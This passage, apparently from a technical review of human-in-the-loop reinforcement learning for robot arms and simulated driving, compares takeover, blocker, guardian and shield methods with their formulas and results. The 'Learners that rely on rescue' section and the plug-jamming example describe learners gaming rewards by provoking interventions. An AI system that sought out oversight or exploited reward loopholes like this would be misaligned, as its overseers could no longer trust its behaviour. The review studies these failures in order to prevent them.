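| HIL-SERL | 98 | 36 | 16 |
| PVP, modified | 100 | 32 | 34 |
| SILRI | 100 | 46 | 66 |
| OHP-RL | 100 | 70 | 68 |

Copying alone did poorly, but adding it to reinforcement learning seems to have helped a great deal with the sandbag. HACO failed, although Peng and colleagues succeeded without a reward. This may be because a person can show good driving at every moment, whereas pressing a bell depends on a brief, precise contact.

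OHP-RL treats a takeover as a comparison between the person's action a_p and the learner's rejected action a_w. It adds this term to the usual loss for the policy's action a:

β(s) · (‖a − a_p‖ − ‖a − a_w‖)

Minimising this loss pulls the learner towards the person's action and away from the rejected one. The weight β comes from a small network that Mo and colleagues call the preference gate. In states where the person took over, the gate's training target is σ(Q(s, a_p) − Q(s, a)), where σ is the logistic function. If the critic's values are 0.7 for the person's action and 0.4 for the learner's current one, the target is σ(0.3) = 0.57. If the learner's action is instead valued 0.3 higher, the target is 0.43. When values stay between 0 and 1, the target stays between 0.27 and 0.73, so the critic cannot completely remove the person's influence.

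It is unclear how much this comparison adds. On the bell task, a fixed weight of 0.5 gave only 76 per cent success, but a gate whose target in takeover states was always 0.5 reached 100 per cent, the same as the full method. Its movements took 3.0 seconds, compared with 2.4 for the full method.

Mo and colleagues also tested poorer corrections in the sandbag task. The person moved the arm to a safe region instead of steering it back towards a good path. SILRI's success rate fell from 66 to 30 per cent, while OHP-RL's fell from 68 to 52. Copying is evidently more sensitive to the quality of the corrections.

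### When people intervene and how well they steer

Teegavarapu and colleagues had eight people with remote-control experience each supervise a simulated arm on three tasks while it trained with HIL-SERL. The 24 runs produced about 200,000 transitions, of which about 40,000 came from takeovers. The researchers also trained a strong reference policy for each task and used its value estimates, V* and Q*, as a benchmark.

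People tended to take over when the robot had stopped getting closer to its goal. Recent progress, V*(sₜ) − V*(sₜ₋ₖ), was lower before takeovers than at other times for every participant and task. The learner's actions, measured by Q*, were about as good just before takeovers as at other times, although researchers who simulate human supervisors often assume that people react to a single bad action.

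Teegavarapu and colleagues turned this into a model of a supervisor who is more likely to take over when progress over the last nine steps is below −0.158. Because the threshold is negative, the model responds to a clear loss of value rather than a mere pause. On held-out data, it predicted 61 per cent of interventions, while a model based on single bad actions predicted 45 per cent. But only 17.5 per cent of its predictions were correct, compared with 11 per cent for the other model and 8 per cent for random guesses. Lack of progress therefore explains part of when people intervene, but much of their timing remains unpredictable.

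The corrections were often poor. Teegavarapu and colleagues estimated how many steps from the goal the robot would be after the person's action and divided this by the number after the best action, so a perfect action scores 1 and worse actions score higher. Recorded demonstrations averaged 1.91 and takeovers 3.16. About 83 per cent of takeovers made slower progress than the reference policy would have, and 30 per cent left the robot further from the goal than before. Still, the person's action was better than the learner's in 52 to 70 per cent of corrections, depending on the participant.

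The problem may be smaller than the figure of 3.16 suggests. A single small movement can hardly triple the time to the goal unless the robot is already very close to it, so part of the figure probably comes from errors in Q* for unfamiliar actions. The participants also had to steer the robot using two camera views on a screen, with controls for only three directions and the gripper. Takeovers also begin in awkward positions that a demonstrator would normally avoid.

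A good correction can also be wrong for a particular learner. If the learner is getting better at grasping an object from the right and a person grasps it from the left, copying both could leave its policy split between the two. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that the learner's final policy often preferred different actions from the person's, and that the policy's actions were at least as good when measured by Q*.

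### A bonus for the person's actions

Q-OIL uses human corrections as suggestions about what to try. It adds a small bonus b to the task reward for every step that a person controls, with b set to 0.025 in most of the experiments. The bonus helps most before the first success, when the learner has no other signal to learn from.

The obvious way to add the bonus would be to include it in the reward and train one critic as usual. But a critic passes value backwards, so the bonus would also reach the actions that made the person step in. Q-OIL therefore trains two critics:

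Q_task(s, a) ← r + γQ_task(s′, a′)

Q_opt(s, a) ← r + b + γQ_task(s′, a′)

The bonus b is zero when the learner is in control. The policy is trained to choose actions with a high optimistic value, Q_opt. Both updates estimate future value with the task critic, which never includes the bonus, so the bonus counts only at the step where the person acted.

An example with three states shows the difference. The plug is either ready above the socket, jammed against the rim, or inserted. From the ready state, the robot can lower the plug, which inserts it and earns a reward of 1, or push it sideways, which jams it. Whenever the plug is jammed, the person frees it and returns it to the ready state, which earns the bonus. With γ = 0.99 and b = 0.025, the critics settle at these values:

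| Action | Task critic | One critic with the bonus | Optimistic critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the plug | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Push it and jam it | 0.980 | 1.244 | 0.980 |
| Free the jammed plug | 0.990 | 1.256 | 1.015 |

With one critic, jamming the plug is worth more than inserting it, because the learner can jam the plug, wait for the person to free it, and repeat forever. Each round takes two steps and earns a bonus of 0.025, for a discounted total of 0.99 × 0.025 / (1 − 0.99²) = 1.244. With two critics, freeing the plug still earns the bonus, but jamming it is worth only 0.980, so inserting the plug is worth more.

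Real tasks are less extreme, because attempts have a time limit and people get tired. In Teegavarapu and colleagues' experiments, performance with one critic fell as the bonus grew, while success with two critics was stable for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5.

The policy also copies the person's actions with a weight of 0.1. As takeovers become rarer, they make up a smaller share of the replay buffer, so the bonus has less effect. Teegavarapu and colleagues argue that the bonus therefore leaves no lasting bias. This holds in the long run, but a run of 10,000 steps is too short for the early takeovers to become a negligible part of the data.

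### Results from small samples

Four people then supervised six methods on two simulated tasks, for 8,000 steps on one and 12,000 on the other. Q-OIL had the highest success rates and needed the fewest interventions. The methods ranked in the same order when the progress-based model replaced the people. The order changed with other simulated supervisors, and one that reacted to single bad actions favoured HG-DAgger. Published comparisons that rely on such supervisors could therefore be misleading, although this test was small, with only six methods and four people.

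The tasks on a real arm were to put a pen in a bowl, unbutton a shirt and insert a peg. Teegavarapu and colleagues report success rates 10 to 50 per cent higher than with the other methods, with almost 30 per cent less human effort. One person supervised the training, and each test had only 10 to 20 attempts.

The researchers also used Q-OIL to learn corrections to a pre-trained vision-language-action model that controls two arms. With Q-OIL, the robot put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 15 of 30 attempts. It never succeeded with reinforcement learning that included copying but not the bonus. When pouring coffee beans from a test tube, the robot succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts with Q-OIL and 3 of 10 with the other method, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

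Q-OIL's lead was largest when the corrections came from the weakest supervisors, which succeeded in only 42 to 58 per cent of attempts. When a simulated supervisor always succeeded at the task, most methods learned well and HG-DAgger was competitive.

HIL-SERL and RLIF failed to learn the two simulated tasks under human supervision. The small budget probably explains much of the difference from the strong real-robot results that Teegavarapu and colleagues credit to HIL-SERL. In *UniIntervene++*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained a real arm for 18,000 to 82,000 steps, depending on the task, which took 29 to 131 minutes. At that pace, 10,000 steps take about 16 minutes. With matched budgets, HIL-SERL reached an average success rate of 84 per cent on their five tasks. In the AutoSERL experiments, HIL-SERL needed at least 45 minutes for every task except the two plug insertions.

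The eight-person study gave similar evidence. HIL-SERL trained for an average of about 8,300 steps per run, and its final policies succeeded in roughly 70 to 80 per cent of attempts. The arm and the goal had fixed starting positions in that study, whereas the later comparison varied the arm's starting position. HIL-SERL thus appears to need more practice when the starting conditions vary, and Q-OIL's advantage is mainly evidence that it learns faster early on.

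### Inconsistent timing

RLIF depends on when people take over, and people are inconsistent about this. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) showed two operators 100 videos of robots failing at tasks. Each operator watched every video five times and marked when they would intervene. More than half of the interventions differed in timing by over 10 frames, or a third of a second. For one operator, 13 per cent differed by more than 100 frames, or 3.3 seconds. A robot that moves ten times a second makes 33 movements in that time, so a penalty on the last one could fall many movements away from the actual mistake. Live supervision may produce different errors, since an operator who has seen a video before knows what will go wrong.

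GAINS keeps a penalty of −1 for the step before a takeover and adds a reward of 10 for success. Its critic estimates the whole range of possible returns from an action, not just the average as an ordinary critic does. During practice, the learner compares the less favourable outcomes of several actions and picks the action for which those outcomes are best.

Suppose one action leads to a return of 10 half the time and −1 otherwise, while another always leads to 4. The average returns are 4.5 and 4, so an ordinary critic rates the first action higher. If the learner averages only the worst 70 per cent of outcomes, the values become 2.1 and 4, and it picks the second. A learner trained this way therefore tends to avoid actions that sometimes provoke a takeover, even if the person is inconsistent about when to intervene.

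In a simulated box-arranging task, GAINS reached a success rate of 94 per cent, which Zhang and colleagues describe as 44 per cent better than RLIF and 67 per cent better than HIL-SERL. On two real tasks, picking up a spoon and inserting a USB plug, its success rate exceeded 90 per cent within 35 to 60 minutes. RLIF did poorly on the USB task. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the operator could not see the plug well, so intervened late or at the wrong moments.

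The simulations are limited evidence about human corrections, because people chose when to intervene but trained policies carried out the corrections. On the two tasks where GAINS clearly won, those policies had been trained with GAINS. When Zhang and colleagues removed components one at a time, removing a setting that helps the critic learn from large, rare rewards caused the largest drop in success, 30.7 per cent. Removing the cautious choice of actions caused a drop of 13.4 per cent. Some of GAINS's advantage therefore probably has little to do with the inconsistent timing of interventions.

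### Taking over a humanoid

A humanoid robot with dexterous hands is much harder to steer than an arm with a gripper. In *ROVE* (2026), a paper from XPENG Robotics and three universities, a supervisor pauses the robot when it is about to fail. An operator wearing a virtual-reality headset then matches the robot's pose as closely as possible, and the robot begins to follow the operator's body and hands. At first, in what the paper calls the adaptation stage, even skilled operators often hesitate, pull a hand back, or take time to get used to the robot's position.

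The robot did worse on both test tasks when it was trained with HG-DAgger to copy these takeovers than when it was trained only on demonstrations. It also often hesitated, as the operators had.

ROVE instead trains a critic to distinguish the useful parts of a takeover from the rest. The robot loses 1 point for every step and 500 for a failed attempt. When a person takes over, the 500-point penalty falls at the end of the adaptation stage. If the operator then needs another 100 steps to finish, states just after the penalty have a value of about −100, and those before it about −600. The hesitant movements therefore get no credit for the later success. The critic also gives more weight to good outcomes than to bad ones, so that many failures don't outweigh a few successful recoveries. The policy trains on all the data, with labels that mark which blocks of actions had a high advantage, and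 the robot then favours actions that fit the "high" label.

Over three rounds of practice and retraining, success at wiping marks off a whiteboard rose from 9 to 16 of 20 attempts, and success at putting bread in a toaster rose from 17 to 26 of 30. The position of the penalty may matter. In a version of the whiteboard experiment with a longer planning horizon, moving the penalty to the start of the takeover, roughly where RLIF puts it, reduced success from 65 to 50 per cent, but this is a difference of only three successes in 20 attempts.

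### Programs that take over from people

Even good use of corrections leaves a person steering the robot for much of the training. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, train a program to do most of this work. It estimates the value V of the current situation and adds up how far recent progress has fallen short of what it expects:

R = (1 − V) · Σᵢ γ_rⁱ (ε − ΔVₜ₋ᵢ)

The ΔV terms are the changes in value at recent steps, ε is the expected gain per step, and γ_r makes older steps count for less. If ε is 0.02 and the value has stayed at 0.4 for ten steps, the shortfalls add up to 0.2 before discounting, and R is 0.12. A short dip while the plug touches the socket has little effect, but lasting stagnation eventually triggers an intervention. This is close to the behaviour Teegavarapu and colleagues observed in people.

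The program then searches a memory of past interventions for a similar situation and selects a promising state that the robot reached later in that attempt. A separate policy steers the robot towards this state, and then the learner continues.

Deng and colleagues added this program to HIL-SERL and tested it on five real tasks, such as inserting a memory module and folding a towel. The share of training steps under human control fell from 34.3 to 14.6 per cent. They report this as 57 per cent fewer human interventions, but the figure measures time at the controls, not the number of takeovers. The average success rate rose from 81 to 88 per cent, with 20 test attempts per task. However, the program had already learned from recorded successes, failures and interventions, and the comparison does not count the human work of collecting them.

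UniIntervene++ learns when to intervene while the robot is training. A scheduler repeatedly gives control to the learner, to a trajectory correction that steers the gripper back to a recorded demonstration, or to CodePolicy, a program that plans movements from the estimated positions of the objects. The scheduler estimates the value of each option, with a small penalty for using either kind of help. To keep reliable help from displacing the learner, it also reserves periods in which the learner must act alone, and lengthens them after repeated good progress.

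Lin and colleagues tested the system on five real tasks, with 60 test attempts per task. The figures are averages in per cent.

| Method | Success rate | Training steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.7 | 54.0 |
| AutoSERL | 73.7 | 14.3 |
| UniIntervene | 83.7 | 18.8 |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.7 | 0.8 |

People or programs still controlled 56 per cent of the training steps on average, with programs doing nearly all of this. But the learner became more independent during training. In a task that required moving a ring, its share of control rose from 36 to 91 per cent, and its success rate without help rose from zero to 88 per cent.

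Most of the benefit seems to come from having a capable program. When Lin and colleagues removed CodePolicy, the learner never succeeded at either of the two tasks they tested. Choosing among the three options with fixed probabilities gave success rates of 75 and 80 per cent, compared with 88 and 85 per cent with the learned scheduler. The method therefore requires someone to write a program that can already do much of the task.

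The amount of human control also depends heavily on the operator and the set-up, so comparisons between papers are unreliable. Two papers from Nanyang Technological University include a whiteboard-wiping task. HIL-SERL's share of human control on this task was 30.5 per cent in the earlier paper and 63.1 per cent in the later one, while UniIntervene's was 10.9 per cent in both.

A person can still override any of the three options in UniIntervene++. Lin and colleagues write that people mostly had to step in early in training, when the inexperienced learner could move the robot into an unsafe state. The operator rarely steers but has to watch closely enough to stop a dangerous movement in time.

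## Blocking dangerous actions during training

A guard that only blocks harmful actions does not have to be able to do the task. Researchers may claim that training under such a guard reduces harm during learning, or that the finished policy acts safely by itself. These claims need separate evidence. A driving instructor who brakes before every junction prevents accidents during lessons, but the pupil may never learn to brake. A program that crashes thousands of times in a simulator may still learn to drive safely. In *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026), takeovers both prevent a dangerous action at the time and give the learner a demonstration for a situation it handles badly.

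### Four and a half hours of blocking

In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues tested whether a program could learn a task without a single catastrophe. They call an action catastrophic if the overseer considers it unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. A program learning to drive may go too slowly, for example, but it must never hit a pedestrian.

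In their method, a person sees every action before the learner carries it out. If the action is catastrophic, the person sends a safe one to the game instead, and the learner receives a penalty in place of the usual reward. The program records each proposed action and whether the person blocked it. A neural network, the blocker, learns from these records to imitate the person's decisions and then permanently takes over the job. Saunders and colleagues chose the blocker's cut-off so that it would miss as few catastrophes as possible, even if it sometimes blocked harmless actions.

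The experiments used three Atari games, each with its own definition of a catastrophe. In Pong, a catastrophe was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders, it was shooting one's own defensive barriers. In Road Runner, it was losing a life on the first level, usually by touching the coyote that chases the player. For the first 4.5 hours of training, one of two team members watched every frame of a slowed-down game. The blocker then replaced the human for another 12 to 24 hours at normal speed.

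Without oversight, the learner caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With oversight, it caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still played well. In Road Runner, oversight reduced deaths from one in 200 frames to one in 10,000 but did not eliminate them. The learned blocker was therefore not reliable in this harder game, where catastrophes are more varied.

The guarded learners improved faster and reached higher scores than learners that only received penalties, so blocking did not seem to slow learning. The Pong blocker also worked for learners it had not been trained with. It stopped every catastrophe even when the learner had previously received rewards for entering the forbidden zone.

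### Why penalties were not enough

Penalizing catastrophes heavily without blocking them is simpler, but the learner has to cause a few before it knows they are bad, and it may not stop even then. Saunders and colleagues tested this with a learner whose catastrophic actions were blocked by a person at first and afterwards only penalized. The rate of catastrophes did not appear to be falling to zero in any of the games, even in Pong and Road Runner, where the penalty was larger than anything the learner could earn in an attempt.

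In Pong, the learner kept causing catastrophes because it forgot to avoid the forbidden zone. Once a learner has mastered the game, it rarely enters the zone, so its recent experience contains no examples of the penalty. Because the network uses the same weights in every situation, updates from the rest of the game can gradually undo what it learned about the zone, until it causes another catastrophe and learns to avoid the zone again.

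Saunders and colleagues counted how often a guarded learner attempted a catastrophe after mastering the game. It did so 0.012 times per episode, or about once in 80 episodes. When they made it always choose its most probable action, the rate was higher, at 0.079. When they switched off learning instead, the rate fell to 0.003, and with both changes it was zero. While learning continued, the probability of a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 0.3.

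These results are good evidence that a learner needs its dangerous actions blocked for as long as it keeps training. They are less worrying for a finished policy, because freezing the network also stops the forgetting.

### Harms that can still be averted

The Atari experiments used only catastrophes that the overseer could prevent at the last moment. In Pong, the overseer can keep the paddle out of the forbidden zone by moving it upwards when it is about to enter, which takes no skill at the game.

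Other harms are already unavoidable when they become obvious. A player who is about to lose a point in Pong often cannot save it, because the decisive mistake happened hundreds of frames earlier. To prevent lost points, an overseer would have to recognise that mistake, which requires a good understanding of the game. Driving involves both kinds of harm. A driver can usually correct a car that drifts towards the kerb, but braking may not help a car that has entered an icy bend too fast.

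The task also has to be slow enough for a person to react. Saunders and colleagues assume that a person needs at least a tenth of a second to judge an observation, and their overseers took 0.8 seconds on average. They could slow down an Atari game to allow for this. That isn't possible with traffic on a public road, where a car at 100 km/h covers 22 metres in 0.8 seconds.

### The cost of watching

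Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time C needed to train a blocker as

C = t × ρ × N

where t is the time a person takes to judge one observation, N is the number of examples of catastrophes the blocker needs, and ρ is the number of observations the person has to watch for each example. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which gives 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

This took little human time because ρ was low. An untrained learner constantly attempts catastrophes, so the person quickly collects examples. After 200,000 frames, the Pong learner had become more careful and ρ had risen to about 100,000. If the experiment had begun with such a learner, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days without a break, or roughly 11 months at eight hours a day. Careful learners therefore take much more human time to guard this way, even though they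 cause less harm.

Human oversight can also take too long when dangers appear late in a task. In Montezuma's Revenge, an overseer might want to stop the player from walking off ledges. Learning algorithms of the time could need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges. Saunders and colleagues estimate that watching those frames would take at least a year. At 0.8 seconds per frame, it would take two and a half years of continuous watching.

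They suggest several ways to reduce the work. The learner could deliberately attempt many catastrophes early on, while a person is there to block them. Blockers could learn from fewer examples, or the person could take breaks when the learner is far from danger, provided that a program reliably recognises when to call the person back. They did not test these suggestions in their experiments. The human workload is still a concern in more recent work. For example, *From Learning to Mastery* (2025) notes that continuous human oversight of driving systems demands a lot of operators and complicates large-scale use.

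### Blockers with fewer labels

*Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues, 2019) tries to reduce the human's work by using a learner that plans ahead. The learner first learns to predict the results of its actions. It then compares the predicted outcomes of random action sequences and takes the first step of the best one. After 200 episodes, its successful attempts serve as examples for an ordinary learner, which continues practising.

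The experiments used two small grid worlds, one with fire and one with an island surrounded by water. A person blocked dangerous moves for up to 1,000 steps, and a learned blocker then took over. The table shows how often each learner entered the fire or water during training.

| Learner | Fire | Water |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 162 | 188 |
| Ordinary, with blocker | 54 | 157 |
| Planning first | 49 | 100 |
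| Planning first, with blocker | 7 | 22 |

The planning learner had fewer accidents even without a blocker, and adding a blocker to it worked best. The blocker did not stop all accidents, although in a separate test with 1,000 labelled steps from the island, it caught 96 or 100 per cent of the dangerous moves, depending on which type of learner had produced the data.

A blocker can pass such a test and still fail in use, because the learner's behaviour changes during training and leads it into situations the person never labelled. Even if the miss rate stayed at 4 per cent, a hundred dangerous attempts would lead to four accidents on average, which is too many for a blocker that must prevent every accident. Prakash and colleagues deliberately used imperfect blockers to make the differences between learners visible, so more labels might have reduced these numbers.

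### A guardian that knows how to drive

In driving, a guard often has to do more than cancel an action. It may have to steer around an obstacle and return the car to its lane. Peng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, use a trained driving policy as the guard, or guardian. Their method, EGPO, compares the learner's action a with what the guardian would do in the same state s. The guardian's policy E assigns a probability to every action, and the rule is

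if E(a|s) ≥ η, the learner acts, and otherwise the guardian acts

where η is a threshold that the designer chooses.

This should be safe, and the reason is easiest to see when there are only a few possible actions. Suppose the guardian chooses a dangerous action at most once in 1,000 steps, and η is 0.05. The learner may then take only actions that the guardian would choose at least 5 per cent of the time. This rules out any dangerous action, because the guardian would choose one at most 0.1 per cent of the time.

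Steering and acceleration are continuous, so E is a probability density and the argument is more complicated. Let p be the largest probability that the guardian acts dangerously in any state. Peng and colleagues show that the dangerous part of the permitted actions has a size of at most p/η. From this they derive a bound on the expected number of dangerous events during an attempt, with later events counting for less:

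V ≤ p/(1 − γ) · [1 + 1/η + γK/(1 − γ)]

K is the size of the largest permitted set in any state. With p = 0.0001, γ = 0.99, η = 0.05 and K = 1, the bound is 0.01 × (1 + 20 + 99) = 1.2. The corresponding bound for the guardian driving alone is 0.01, so the learner's guarantee is 120 times weaker. A higher η lowers the bound but leaves the learner less freedom to explore.

The proof has two weaknesses. It assumes that the guardian is safe in every state, including those the learner has steered the car into. No guardian can be if the learner can create a situation in which a crash is unavoidable. The proof also implicitly assumes that the learner's probability density never exceeds 1, so a learner that settled on one of the few dangerous actions in the permitted set could break the bound.

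### Accidents during and after training

Peng and colleagues tested EGPO in MetaDrive, a simulator that generates roads with traffic, cones and broken-down vehicles. They trained on 100 road scenes and tested on 50 others, where the learner drove without the guardian. The learner used soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy method. The imitation methods and conservative Q-learning, which learns only from recordings, learned from 250,000 steps of the guardian's driving.

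| Method | Accidents per test drive | Drives completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The guardian itself | 1.26 | 86 |
| EGPO | 0.56 | 85 |
| SAC, accidents subtracted from the reward | 8.68 | 68 |
| SAC, with a limit on accidents | 2.21 | 65 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 0.24 | 72 |
| DAgger | 0.67 | 66 |
| Behaviour cloning | 0.13 | 57 |

EGPO produced a much safer driver than ordinary reinforcement learning. This driver completed as many drives as its guardian, with fewer accidents. Behaviour cloning had the fewest accidents, but its cars often failed to arrive and averaged 15 km/h, compared with 28 km/h for EGPO. During training, EGPO had almost no accidents per drive, fewer than the guardian on its own. Training lasted about 200,000 steps, or 11 hours of driving.

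In a smaller experiment, a person guarded the learner on a single map, and the learner had about six accidents in 15,000 training steps. SAC with a limit on accidents had about 450 in the 185,000 steps it needed to reach a similar success rate. This is 74 times as many, because SAC had about six times as many accidents per step and needed about twelve times as many steps. A guard can therefore reduce harm just by shortening training.

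The finished policies do not show the same advantage. The policy trained with the human guard averaged 0.12 accidents per test drive and completed 90 per cent of drives, while the one trained without the guard averaged 0.06 and completed 94 per cent. These differences are small compared with the variation between drives, so the experiment supports the claim that the guard makes training safer, but not that it makes the final policy safer.

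Peng and colleagues also repeated the main experiment with weaker guardians, which completed only 60 or 30 per cent of drives. The weaker the guardian, the more accidents the learner had in training and the worse its final policy was.

### A person who takes over late

*Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (Li, Peng and Zhou, 2022) replaces the guardian's rule with a person's judgement. In its method, HACO, the person watches the simulated car and takes over when the situation looks dangerous or the car is driving badly. As in PVP, the learner gets no task reward, and its critic gives the person's actions higher values than the learner's rejected ones. A separate critic estimates the future penalty for takeovers. Li and colleagues report that cars trained with HACO drove more safely in unfamiliar traffic than cars trained by ordinary reinforcement learning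 or imitation.

A human guard sometimes fails to react and lets a dangerous action through. Suppose the person misses a dangerous action with probability at most q in any state, and drives dangerously with probability at most p after taking over. The risk per step is then at most p + q, so the discounted total is at most (p + q)/(1 − γ). With p = 0.0001, q = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 0.11. Missed interventions account for 0.10 of it, so in this example the person's attention matters much more for safety than their driving skill.

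Late reactions also confuse the learner. If the car drifts towards a barrier and begins to steer away just as the person grabs the wheel, a fixed penalty for causing a takeover falls on the correction instead of the drift. HACO therefore makes the penalty depend on how much the learner's action a differs in direction from the person's action h:

C = 1 − (a · h) / (‖a‖ ‖h‖)

Suppose an action consists of steering and acceleration, and the person chooses (−0.8, −0.6). The penalty is 0.04 if the learner was choosing (−0.6, −0.8) and 1.96 if it was choosing (0.6, 0.8). The penalty applies only at the first step of a takeover, and it worked better than a constant one in Li and colleagues' tests. However, it ignores the size of an action, so a learner that brakes at a tenth of the necessary force, in the right direction, receives no penalty.

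Slow policy updates can cause problems even when the person reacts in time. In *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems*, Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues (2018) let a person override a simulated drone with a joystick and updated the policy as soon as new corrections arrived. They argue that if updates come much later, the person has to keep correcting the same mistake without seeing any effect, which can make training unstable.

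### Surpassing a weak teacher

EGPO's rule has a drawback when the guardian is mediocre, because it blocks good actions that the guardian would not take. Suppose the learner's car is behind a slow vehicle and could safely overtake. A cautious guardian that always stays behind gives overtaking a very low probability, so it takes control whenever the learner tries to overtake, and the learner never discovers that overtaking works.

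Xue, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations*, judge the learner's action by its expected return instead. They call the guardian the teacher, and it takes over if

V_T(s) − Q_T(s, a) > m

V_T(s) is the teacher's expected return from the current state s, and Q_T(s, a) is the expected return if the learner takes action a and the teacher drives from then on. The margin m is the largest drop in expected return the rule allows in one step. In practice, the rule averages over the actions the learner might choose.

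Suppose V_T is 40 behind the slow vehicle and m is 1.2, the value used in the experiments. If the learner pulls out into an empty lane, Q_T might be 41, so the teacher lets it continue. If another car is approaching in that lane, Q_T might be 15, and the teacher takes over. The teacher itself never has to overtake, as long as its value estimates are higher for promising positions than for dangerous ones.

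The rule also limits how badly the mixture of learner and teacher can perform. The difference between the mixture's return and the teacher's equals the sum of the advantages Q_T − V_T of all the actions along the way, discounted over time. The teacher's own actions have an average advantage of zero. The learner's actions have an advantage of at least −m, since otherwise the teacher would have intervened. Adding up these losses gives

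J(mixture) ≥ J(teacher) − (1 − β)m/(1 − γ)

where β is the teacher's share of control. There is no corresponding upper limit, because the rule never stops an action for being better than the teacher's. With EGPO's kind of rule, by contrast, the mixture has to behave like the teacher, so its return cannot differ much from the teacher's in either direction.

The lower bound is weak in practice. With m = 1.2 and γ = 0.99, a teacher that rarely intervenes could allow a loss of almost 120, while reaching the destination is worth only 20. A learner could lose 1.1 at every step without triggering a takeover.

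For safety, Xue and colleagues subtract w times the number of accidents from the reward before calculating the values. The expected number of accidents C then has the bound

C(mixture) ≤ C(teacher) + (1 − β)m/[w(1 − γ)] + [J(mixture) − J(teacher)]/w

A dangerous teacher therefore still weakens the safety guarantee, even though a slow one no longer limits the return. The bound also allows more accidents as the learner's return rises above the teacher's, because the last term grows. A larger w makes this increase smaller.

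Xue and colleagues tested their method, TS2C, in MetaDrive with good, medium and poor teachers. The learner reached about the same return with all three within 200,000 steps, but the medium and poor teachers clearly limited EGPO. TS2C also had fewer training accidents than EGPO, and fewer than SAC or PPO without a teacher. The paper plots the accident counts over four runs but does not list them. On a simple pendulum task, EGPO did better than TS2C, probably because the best action there was close to the teacher's.

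These results depend on accurate value estimates. TS2C trains ten value networks while the teacher drives for 50,000 steps with random noise added to its actions. If their estimates for a state differ widely, the teacher takes over. This helps in unfamiliar situations, but it does not catch errors that the networks share. Unlike HACO, TS2C also needs a task reward.

### Learners that rely on rescue

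A guard that takes over in dangerous situations can teach the learner to seek them out. If a skilled driver always takes control when a car nears the edge of the road, the learner can get high rewards by steering towards the edge. It then has few accidents during training, but still heads for the edge once the guard is removed.

When Peng and colleagues removed EGPO's limit on takeovers, the learner drove straight towards the edge of the road and the guardian intervened constantly. The trained policy completed none of its test drives. It had one accident per drive, fewer than the guardian's 1.26, because each drive ended when the car left the road. Accident counts are therefore hard to interpret without the policy's success rate or the distance it covered.

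A reward for expert actions can teach a learner to seek interventions, just as a bonus for being freed can teach a robot to jam a plug repeatedly. In preliminary experiments for *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025) gave a reward of +1 for every step under human control. The learner misbehaved constantly to keep the person in control and learned nothing else, however much help it received.

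The usual remedy is to penalize takeovers. EGPO sets a limit of 20 takeover steps per drive and raises the penalty when the learner exceeds it. HACO penalizes the difference between the learner's action and the human's, while TS2C subtracts 1 from the reward just before each takeover. *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) penalizes both takeovers and safety violations, which makes sense because a takeover penalty covers only the dangers that the guard notices. Another option is to reduce the teacher's involvement as the learner becomes safer, as *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (2026) does for lane changes.

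The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends that when the guard replaces an action, the critic learn from the action the robot carried out. Suppose the learner proposes pressing a plug hard, and the guard substitutes a gentle movement that succeeds. If the critic credits the success to pressing hard, the learner will keep proposing it. Crediting the gentle movement prevents this error but does not teach the learner that pressing hard was dangerous. Saunders and colleagues' method teaches this by penalizing the learner for blocked actions.

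### Shields in recent experiments

Much of the recent work that measures harm during training uses shields, programs that reject or change unsafe actions before they take effect. A shield can remove dangerous actions when the agent chooses from a short list, or replace a dangerous action with a nearby safe one when the agent's movements are continuous. Unlike a blocker that imitates a person, a shield can calculate risks from a model of the task.

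*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests shielding in grid worlds, including one where the learner can slip into lava. Before training, a program calculates the risk of every action in every state, and the shield removes actions whose risk exceeds a threshold, such as 0.01 or 0.001. Averaged over five runs, the shielded learners earned high rewards early and had only a few accidents. An unshielded learner eventually earned a reasonable reward but had accidents throughout training.

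The shield in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) starts with incomplete information and improves it through measurements. For a simulated train, for example, it can reduce its estimate of the braking distance as evidence accumulates, which gives the learner more freedom. In the experiments, shielded learners never reached an unsafe state, while unshielded learners did so during training and, in all but one environment, afterwards.

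These results support the claim that shielding makes training safer when the designer has a good model of the danger, but they do not show that the policy would be safe without its shield. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) guarantees a robot's safety if the shield stays in use and the robot starts in a state from which the fallback controller can keep it safe. According to the same paper, a shield that waits until the last moment can reduce performance because it may force the robot into a safe but inefficient manoeuvre. A shield that looks further ahead could choose a better route earlier.

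Without a model, the shield also has to learn, and it faces the same difficulty as the learner. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates its shield from the data collected during training. The learner sometimes has to try actions the shield forbids to find out whether the shield is too strict, so improving exploration makes training less safe. *RECREG* (2026) warns that if an inaccurate shield lets dangerous but rewarding actions through at first, the learner may get stuck proposing them. It therefore changes the learner's value updates to account for safety as well as reward.

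Evidence from physical robots is thinner. The driving results for EGPO, HACO and TS2C all come from simulators, where a late takeover costs nothing.

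## Guarantees from asking an expert before acting

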